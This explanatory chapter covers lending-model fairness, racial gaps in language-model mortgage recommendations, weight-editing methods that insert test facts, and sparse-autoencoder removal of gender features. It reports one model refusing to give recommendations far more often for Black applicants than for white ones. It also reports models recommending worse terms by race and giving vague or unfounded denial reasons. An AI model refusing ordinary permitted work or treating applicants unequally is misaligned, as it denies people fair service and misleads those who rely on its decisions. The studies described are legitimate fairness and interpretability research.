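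Earnest's model for refinancing student loans started as a scorecard. People chose its inputs and weights based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often former students of a given college default on their loans. The rate had its own subscore, and the Attorney General alleges that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in both approvals and loan terms.

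Anyone at Earnest who opened the scorecard could have seen this input and removed it. But the company allegedly did not test how the input affected different groups. No one could work out that effect from the points alone, because it also depends on which colleges the applicants in each group attended.

Removing an input from one model may not be enough either. According to the Attorney General, Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained on such decisions can learn their pattern from other inputs, even without the input that first caused it.

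Earnest's staff could also override the scores. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 individual underwriters could in practice change both approvals and prices. They had five pages of factors to consider and no rule for weighing them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The Attorney General says that some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes, and that Earnest had no established way of recording why.

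An override can correct the model's mistake about one person, but it changes only that person's result. An edited curve applies to everyone in the same range, and others can inspect it later. Lenders need to record overrides so that someone can check whether they help some groups more than others. Human discretion isn't necessarily fairer than software. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that minority borrowers had less access to credit than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same loan officer. Lenders' use of automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

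Under the settlement, Earnest may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank as inputs. It must also stop automatically rejecting non-citizens without a green card, and no model may replicate that rule. Every year it must test its models and automatic rejection rules for unfair effects on groups. It must also keep records of its models' parameters, and check and document staff decisions to override scores. The annual tests are important because a ban covers only the inputs it names, and other information about an applicant's education might have some of the same effect.

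Earnest also gave some applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal, according to the Attorney General. Employees had to choose reasons from a menu that sometimes lacked inputs such as the Cohort Default Rate, so they picked other reasons. Applicants could therefore get an inaccurate explanation even when the score itself was readable.

### A mortgage decision by a language model

Lenders who rent a language model can't correct its weights, but they can change its input. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps, using 1,000 mortgage applications that American lenders had reported to the government. They made six versions of each application, 6,000 in all, by combining a credit score of 640, 715 or 790 with a label identifying the applicant as Black or white. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to recommend whether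 to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce approval as much, and by about 30 points to raise the rate as much.

The gaps were wider for people with weak credit. At a credit score of 654, the gap was 13.3 percentage points in approval and 0.47 percentage points in the interest rate. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

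Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All of them suggested higher rates for Black applicants, but the approval gap ranged from zero to 32 points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often declined to make a recommendation when the applicant was Black, sometimes with the explanation that race should not be a factor. This safeguard was itself a difference in treatment, because the model gave a usable answer for 74% of applications from Black applicants and nearly 100% of those from white applicants.

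### Adding one sentence or leaving out race

The researchers then put the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A different sentence, telling GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair-lending laws, reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by about 30%.

The edit was effective for approvals and partly effective for rates, but its locality was imperfect. The sentence also lowered the rates suggested for white applicants by 0.11 points on average and made credit scores matter slightly less to those rates, though nobody had asked for either change. In a scorecard, setting the points for race to zero would have left the points for credit scores unchanged.

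A lender could leave race out of the prompt. Unlike dropping an input and retraining, this leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so no other input gains weight. In that respect it is closer to Pope and Sydnor's method. The model can still use anything it infers about race from the rest of the application. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with names that most people perceive as Black or white, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the rate gap to 0.10 points. Naming the city in each state with the largest or smallest share of Black residents changed the rate by 0.06 points and had no significant effect on approval.

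They also gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' real credit scores. Without information on race, the model suggested rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, but the gap fell to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. With race stated, a gap of 0.43 points remained after the same adjustment. For this model and these inputs, leaving out race removed most of the adjusted gap.

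Bowen and colleagues argue that the gap that remains when race is stated is bad for profits as well as unfair, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments about equally often. The evidence for equal risk is weak. The estimated difference is 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly −7 to +9, which is wide given that only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The main experiment doesn't depend on this comparison, because it changed only the applicant's race.

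### Later tests with other models

Cook and Kazinnik (2025) also used simulated mortgage applicants who were identical except for race, and found larger racial gaps than those in historical lending. They then traced how information about race moved through the models' layers, which is a step towards changing the activations instead of the prompt.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, left out the applicant's race and varied the neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to a language model twice, once with the figures for its own neighbourhood and once with those for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income, and kept the applicant's finances the same. Three of the four small open models they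 tested, which had 7 or 8 billion weights, denied the minority-area version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York.

They also tried several added instructions. One told the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics, and another told them to act as fair-lending examiners. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, for the three models with clear gaps:

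| Model | No added instruction | Ignore demographics | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The instruction to ignore demographics more than halved one gap and barely changed the others. Telling the models to act as examiners made both Llama models worse. These results are much less encouraging than those for GPT-4 Turbo, where a single sentence worked, but the studies differ in too many ways to show why. Agarwal and colleagues used smaller models, gave them no credit scores and put the instructions in a format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions' effect. Their applications also stated the percentage of minority residents in a line that a lender could delete.

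The fourth model, Mistral-7B, would have passed a test that looked only at decisions, because its average gap was 0.6 points. But its reasons for denying applications differed between areas. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the applications contained no credit history.

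Adding an instruction could make this worse. When Agarwal and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to decide fairly and comply with the law, it gave fewer specific reasons for refusals in minority areas and used "Other" more often. Applicants given "Other" as a reason can't tell what to fix or dispute, much like those who got a substitute reason from Earnest's menu.

Neither study shows how newer models behave. Bowen and colleagues tested systems from 2023 and 2024, and Agarwal and colleagues did not include the large commercial models that lenders are more likely to use. Since the same kind of instruction helped in one model and backfired in another, a lender would have to repeat the paired tests on its own model and prompt, and again whenever either changed.

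## Changing one fact in a language model's weights

Anyone who has a language model's weights can try to change what the model has learned by editing them, instead of adjusting its prompt. Researchers have mostly studied edits that change facts. For example, they alter the weights so that a model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" answers "Paris" instead. False facts make good tests because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so a new answer almost certainly comes from the edit.

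Editing one fact in a language model's weights is the closest counterpart in a large network to changing one term of an additive model. The editor looks for a single entry among billions of weights, replaces it, and hopes nothing else changes.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer adds to these numbers in two ways. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested which of these computations matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes a factual sentence.

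They ran each sentence three times. In the first run they recorded all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, here "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. In the third they added the noise again but restored one of the recorded activations. If the model then gave the right answer, that activation carried the information.

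Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations of the last token of the subject's name in one middle layer recovered 8.7 of these points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward modules. Meng and colleagues concluded that these modules retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when it processes the last token of the name.

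### Rewriting one entry

A feed-forward module has two grids of weights with a non-linear function between them. Multiplying by the second grid, W, works like a lookup in a table. The numbers that go in are the key k, and the numbers that come out are the value v:

W k = v

When the model reads "The Space Needle", it produces a key that represents this subject, and W turns the key into a value that includes the link to Seattle. W does this for every other subject, so no weight belongs to just one key-value pair.

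Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces an entry in three steps:

1. It finds the key k\* by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text and averaging the resulting keys.
2. It searches for a new value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it takes the place of the module's output. A second condition keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" roughly as it was.
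3. It changes W so that k\* leads to v\*, with as little disturbance to the other entries as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here Ŵ is the edited grid and v\* − Wk\* is the required change in the value. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, including which of their coordinates tend to occur together. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a grid of changes. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v\*.

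ROME finds v\*, a list of numbers that makes the model produce the desired word, and the edit works even if nobody understands what those numbers mean. By contrast, a doctor who redraws a risk curve chooses its new height and knows what that height means.

### Spillover to similar subjects

The formula also gives the effect on every other subject. For another key k, the value changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

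So every subject receives the same change, multiplied by a number that depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited subject's key. Suppose that keys have only two coordinates, that the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and that another tower in Seattle has the key (0.8, 0.6). If the coordinates of the earlier keys are uncorrelated, C is diagonal and the multiplier for the other tower is 0.8, so the model may also predict that this tower is in Paris.

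C can prevent this if it contains the right information. Suppose the layer has received only these two keys, equally often. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, −4/3), and its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The edit now changes two weights in opposite directions, and the changes cancel out for the other tower. But a third subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive −0.47 times the change. A real layer's keys have thousands of coordinates, but the layer handles many more subjects than that, so an edit can't leave all the others unchanged.

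Additive models don't have this problem because their bins never overlap. For example, two age ranges have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the multiplier is zero.

### Fine-tuning and the other editors

The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, or continuing to train the model on the new sentence. Each step moves the weights along the gradient, the direction that raises the probability of "Paris" fastest. This training doesn't constrain the model's answers to other sentences, so the model can learn to answer "Paris" for every landmark. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) notes that fine-tuning on one example tends to fit it too closely, even with a limit on how far the weights may move.

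Their method, MEND, trains small auxiliary networks to turn this gradient into a more local change. The networks train on sample edits, each with a rephrased question that should get the new answer and an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. Unlike ROME, which calculates each edit, MEND learns from examples how to make one.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, using 2,000 false facts. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should stay more probable:

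| Method | Edited question | Rephrased question | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model gets almost 90% of the neighbours wrong. Limiting the change to each weight protects them, but the edit then carries over to fewer than half of the rephrased questions. On an older benchmark that asks about random unrelated facts, models edited with any of the methods do about as well as an unedited model, because spillover mostly affects similar subjects.

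*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor record to how earlier researchers implemented it, and finds it competitive when training goes through a whole set of edits in small batches. This finding is less useful to someone who has only one example.

A ROME edit works in only one direction, so editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The edited model also generates false details that fit the edit. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

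ROME also edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands together. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and computes the best compromise between new and old entries instead of fitting each new one exactly. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

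*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects the old entries more strictly. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and allows only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so the value of every sampled key stays the same. In practice, almost no direction is orthogonal to all the sampled keys, so the method uses the directions in which they barely vary.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the share of neighbouring facts that the model still got right fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The formula protects the sampled keys, and a neighbouring fact's key may differ from all of them.

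### Benchmark scores and realistic use

All these scores come from benchmarks that make the task easier than it would be in practice. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing on mistakes that models really make. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, found the ones that the chat model Llama-2-7b got wrong, and used six editing methods to insert the right answers. They applied each edit separately to the original model. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with a success rate of about 96% on standard tests.

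The questions were slightly harder than usual, but most of the gap came from how the benchmarks score answers. They use teacher forcing, which supplies each correct word before the model predicts the next one. If a model is asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics and fails to produce "Wilhelm", it still receives "Wilhelm" before it has to predict "Conrad". The benchmarks also cut the output off at the length of the right answer. Without these aids, an edited model may repeat "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, or give a correct date and then add something false.

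For Llama-3-8b, letting the model's output stop on its own reduced ROME's score from 95% to 48%. With ordinary task instructions before each question, the drop was smaller, from 78% to 56%. A model that only outputs "approve" or "deny" would have less opportunity to fail this way.

Results also varied widely around the 38.5% average. A version of fine-tuning reached 61.1% and ROME 58.5%, but GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, reached only 1.2%. So the older weight editors often work in realistic use, though far less reliably than on benchmarks.

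Repeated editing did much more damage. After 1,000 edits in a row, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly and failed almost all the unrelated questions. Fine-tuning did best on the edited questions, answering 23 to 53% correctly depending on the model, but it also ruined most of the unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit. Its high scores after 2,000 edits come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, not from letting the model write one.

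### Negated questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an edited model has learned the new fact or only a link between two words. One of their edits changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not answer "English" when the prompt ends in "is not".

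They made 2,000 edits, 100 at a time, with each of nine methods on four datasets. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to the original and the negated question:

| Dataset | MEMIT, original | MEMIT, negated | AlphaEdit, original | AlphaEdit, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
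| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Editing a model to deny a statement can teach it to make that statement. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to insert sentences of the form "is not English" into Llama-3-8B. When they then asked the ordinary question, the model answered "English" in 81.5% of the Multi-Counterfact cases.

They also asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for 93.4% of the Multi-Counterfact edits but correctly judged only 37.3% of the matching statements.

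Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits rely on shortcuts, much like attacks that make an image classifier fail by changing a few pixels. This is plausible given how these methods choose keys. ROME takes its key from text that ends with the subject's name, so the key contains little or nothing about the question.

The evidence does not fully support their conclusion that every method collapses on every dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3-8B rarely gave the new answer to negated questions, although fewer edits had worked on that dataset to begin with. The result also needs a comparison with facts that a model learned in ordinary training. If an unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the error comes from how it handles negation, not from editing. After 2,000 edits, some of the errors may also come from accumulated damage to the model.

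### What one example leaves open

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, trace the problem to the edit example. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word after every possible beginning of a text. An edit supplies one short text, such as "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs", and the editor adjusts the model until the model fits that text. Many models fit the text perfectly, but their predictions can differ after any beginning that it does not contain, such as a question about which university the founder of Microsoft attended.

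The fit is perfect when KL[p ‖ P] = 0, where p is the distribution of the edit text, P is the model's distribution, and KL measures the difference between them. If a question z never occurs in the edit text, then p(z) = 0, and the model's answer to z does not affect this measure. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability, because the edit text does not determine which of the fitting models is right.

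The two towers in Seattle are a small example of this. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), so the edit determines only the change to the first weight. Changing the two weights by (1, 0) or by (1, −4/3) moves the Space Needle to Paris equally well, but the first option passes 80% of the change on to the other tower and the second passes on none. The edit example alone doesn't determine which option to use, so ROME uses C to choose.

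The step size used in the search for v\* also matters. Most methods descended from ROME take very large steps and then shrink the result, which gives it an abnormal size. Ye and colleagues reduced the step size in MEMIT from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed more steps. This limited unwanted changes better than MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT that other researchers had designed for that purpose.

An additive model would have the same problem if its editor supplied only a corrected score for one asthmatic patient, because many combinations of curves could produce that score. But the editor who deleted the asthma term chose that term directly instead of working from an example, and the model's structure determined the effect on everyone else.

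A developer can reduce the uncertainty by supplying more examples. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning on many artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all present the new fact as true. The model tends to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions unless the developer takes precautions, such as marking each document with a tag.

### Reasoning from a changed fact

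Ye and colleagues measured the consequences by inserting false facts one at a time. One edit, for example, changes the origin of the British musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. They then tested the model on a different question about the same person, such as his profession. After editing with MEMIT, the models assigned a higher probability to the inserted answer ("Philadelphia" in this example) than to the correct answer to the second question in 72.9% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 70.3% for Mistral-7B and 75.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. Without edits, the figures were between 2 and 6%.

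For the same question about other people, the three figures were only 18 to 21%, a few points higher than for the unedited models. MEMIT had mostly linked the new answer to the person, regardless of the question asked.

These tests have the model complete sentences. Ye and colleagues also asked the edited models questions in an ordinary chat format that require a second step, such as which famous food comes from the city Spike Hughes is from. After the edit, the right answer is cheesesteaks. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it reasoned from the new fact, and the researchers converted the averages to a scale of 100. On a sample of 100 answers, its scores agreed closely with those of human raters.

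The table shows both kinds of result for Qwen3.5-9B. The two middle columns give the share of cases in which the model preferred the new answer where it was wrong:

| Method | Different question, same subject | Same question, different subject | Reasoning score in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.3% | 13.8% | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.7% | 93.1% | 49.6 |
| MEND | 51.3% | 84.4% | 43.0 |
| ROME | 67.3% | 18.4% | 65.8 |
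| MEMIT | 75.3% | 18.6% | 60.8 |

ROME's score of 65.8 is an average over answers that mostly scored very high or very low. The judge gave full marks to 56.7% of the answers and zero to 24.2%. One answer that scored zero, from a model edited with MEMIT, first stated the new fact, then retracted it and relied on the old one.

More capable models made better use of the edits. With MEMIT, the score rose from 47.4 for Qwen1.5-0.5B, the weakest of the four models tested, to 60.8 for Qwen3.5-9B. Ye and colleagues attribute this to such models answering in steps. A model that writes "Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia" can then apply facts it has already learned about Philadelphia, so the edit has to supply only the first step. After editing with ROME, 81.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers went through both steps in order.

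Some of the good answers also contained invented details. After an edit that moved a German railway station to Switzerland, Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed the four Swiss national languages but also placed the station in the canton of Aargau. It is hard to say whether this is an error, because a station in Switzerland has to be in some canton. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists 12 open problems, including how to define the task precisely and whether language models have beliefs that an editor can revise.

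### A shortcut or usable knowledge

Liu and colleagues take the failures as a sign that editing doesn't insert knowledge at all. Ye and colleagues think the usual tests hide what edited models can do, because they don't let a model reason as it would in a chat. The two results are compatible because ROME and MEMIT form a strong link between a subject and an answer. A capable model can reason from that link when a question depends on the edited fact, but the link can also cause errors when the question is about something else.

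The chat results are good evidence that the model can use the new fact, but they do not refute the shortcut explanation. Ye and colleagues did not test negated questions, and in the chat format they scored only questions that depended on the new fact. Their study therefore does not show whether a model that reasons correctly about Philadelphia would also get Spike Hughes's profession wrong in a chat. They also tested each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so they could not have observed the damage from repeated editing.

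This is a weaker result than editing a curve gives someone who wants to remove an unwanted effect. The edit might work in most cases and fail completely in others, and they would have to test it to find out which.

### Facts and decisions about people

These experiments all change facts rather than decisions about people. The nearest evidence comes from *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), which reports that a model's stated opinion was hard to change with any of the editing methods tested. The edited models often left out supporting evidence or gave evidence against the new opinion, and they tended to return to the old one when a user challenged them.

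These methods are harder to apply to an unwanted effect in lending or hiring than to a single fact. The fact about the Space Needle has one subject, which supplies the key, and one new answer, which determines the value. A model that penalises Black applicants may react to thousands of names, and there is no single right answer to insert, because the decision should depend on the rest of the application. Editing the names one at a time would require a long series of edits, and ROME and MEMIT failed worst on those. An editor would need to find something the names share inside the model, such as a direction in its activations.

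## Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Amazon's engineers once tried to remove bias against women from a hiring tool one word at a time. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, describes the project, drawing on accounts from five people familiar with it. In 2014 the company began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models for different jobs and locations on ten years of résumés, mostly from men.

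By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The models penalised résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the models neutral to these terms, but the models could still discriminate through the rest of the roughly 50,000 terms they used. For example, they favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés but would be unlikely to appear on a list of gendered words.

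Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The gender effect was only one reason. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random, so the case doesn't show that the gender effect was impossible to remove. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### What remains after deleting gendered words

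De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured the same problem on public data. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the sentence that named the occupation from each, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. Their simplest model, a logistic regression on the words in each text, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model recognised.

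The researchers then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". The models stayed about as accurate. The gaps between men and women shrank, but large gaps remained in some occupations, and the models still tended to do worse for whichever gender was rarer in an occupation.

Other words still carried some information about gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier correctly predicted a person's gender from the remaining text 65.5 to 68.2% of the time, depending on the type of model. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the neural network put more weight on "women" when it trained without the pronouns. Deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible because there are so many.

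A paired test would have missed these substitutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped only explicitly gendered words such as "she" and left words like "husband" unchanged. The swap changed the prediction for 4.6 to 12.2% of the biographies. They also found that a network trained without "she" reacted strongly to the word when it appeared later. The network represented words as lists of numbers that other software had learned from ordinary text, so it had information about "she" from the start. Anyone who deletes words before training therefore has to delete them from every new biography too.

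### Training data in which gender and occupation coincide

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these biographies to construct a worst case. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier that uses only gender fits such data perfectly. Pope and Sydnor's method, which includes the trait in training and then gives everyone its average value, can't help here because it needs some male nurses or female professors in the data to separate the effect of gender from that of occupation.

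The classifier was a weighted sum of activations from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The researchers tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It predicted the right occupation for 61.9% of them. In 87.4% of cases, it predicted "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignored gender would do this in about 50% of cases.

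For a male nurse or a female professor, gender and occupation point to different answers, so every answer the classifier gives matches either the person's gender or their occupation, but not both. The two figures together imply that its answers matched gender for about three quarters of these people.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To remove gender from the activations, an editor first has to find it there. Single neurons mix too many concepts to show it, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as readable features. A sparse autoencoder works as follows:

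1. The encoder multiplies the activations x by a grid of weights and sets negative results to zero. This gives the feature values f₁, f₂ and so on. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there were numbers in x.
2. The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction v and adds the directions up in proportion to the feature values. The result, x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b, should be close to x. The constant b is the same for every text.
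3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first part of this sum is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given word, and λ sets its strength.
4. A person names a feature by reading the texts in which its value is highest.

An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and there are three features: nursing, with the direction (1, 0); female, with (0.6, 0.8); and academic, with (0, 1). The biography of a female nurse produces the activations (1.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can represent them as 1 × nursing + 1 × female, or as 1.6 × nursing + 0.8 × academic. Both are exact, but the feature values add up to 2.0 in the first version and 2.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Setting the female feature to zero then leaves only the nursing direction, (1,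 0).

In a real network the reconstruction is imperfect, and the autoencoders in this experiment missed 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations. Marks and colleagues add the missing part back so that the language model keeps working normally, but nobody can interpret that part, and it may contain some information about gender.

### Switching off the gender features

Their editing procedure, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), begins by estimating how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a feature. They identified 67 influential features this way.

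Next, a person judges whether each of these features is relevant to the task. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, with the 55 features still set to zero.

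The table compares the results with those of a classifier trained on balanced data. The last column gives the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

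SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, even though the classifier never trained on a male nurse or a female professor. Retraining could have brought the gender effect back through other features, just as refitting the pairs in the pneumonia model can restore the effect of asthma, but the classifier's low accuracy on gender shows that this hardly happened.

Human judgement also compared well with automatic selection. The researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and switched those off instead. Average accuracy on occupation was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. Switching off 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data raised accuracy on occupation to just 75.5%. The researchers could not try SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

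### A simpler edit with the same result

These numbers look less impressive next to those from a method that takes much less work. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on an online forum, reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies also solves the problem. A classifier trained on the remaining text, using activations from an early layer of Pythia-70M, reached 93.7% accuracy on occupation and 89.2% for the worst group. Accuracy was lower, at 86.5%, with the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

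The post also shows that much of SHIFT's success came from the same words. Ten of the 55 features came from the point where the language model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with others. Switching off only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84% from switching off the other 45.

This seems to contradict the 2019 study, where deleting such words left large gaps. The results probably differ because professors and nurses are easy to tell apart. Their biographies share little vocabulary, so a classifier without pronouns has plenty of better evidence than words like "husband". De-Arteaga and colleagues used 28 occupations, including pairs as similar as physician and surgeon, and a weak hint about gender is more useful to a model when it has to separate such similar occupations.

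One commenter on the post agreed that the simpler method matches SHIFT on this task, but pointed out that SHIFT can expose an effect nobody has noticed, while deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. Amazon needed a method that could find such unnoticed effects. Still, a feature that responds to "executed" and "captured" would have been hard to judge, and an engineer might well have kept it because the verbs describe work.

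### The cost of finding and judging features

Each autoencoder in the original experiment trained on about two billion tokens. A new language model needs new autoencoders, but they only have to be trained once, and better designs have reduced the training required. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reached 90% accuracy on the professors and nurses with a single autoencoder of a newer type, where Marks and colleagues had used sixteen.

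They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the texts for each feature and rate how closely the feature was related to gender or to an occupation. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation, where 1 is perfect agreement. It tended to miss related features, so relying on its ratings might leave some gender features in place.

To compare autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues calculate what share of the possible improvement an edit achieves:

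score = (accuracy after the edit − original accuracy) / (accuracy with ideal training − original accuracy)

For the 55 features without retraining, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. The same calculation for the worst group gives 0.76, so an average can make an edit look more complete than it is. *SAEBench* (2025) turned this score into a standard test, and developers now use it to compare new designs. *Aligned Training* (2026), for instance, reports consistently higher scores on a model with 160 million weights. *ClasSAE* (2026) ties features to known categories during training, which makes precise edits easier, but the autoencoder reproduces the activations somewhat less accurately.

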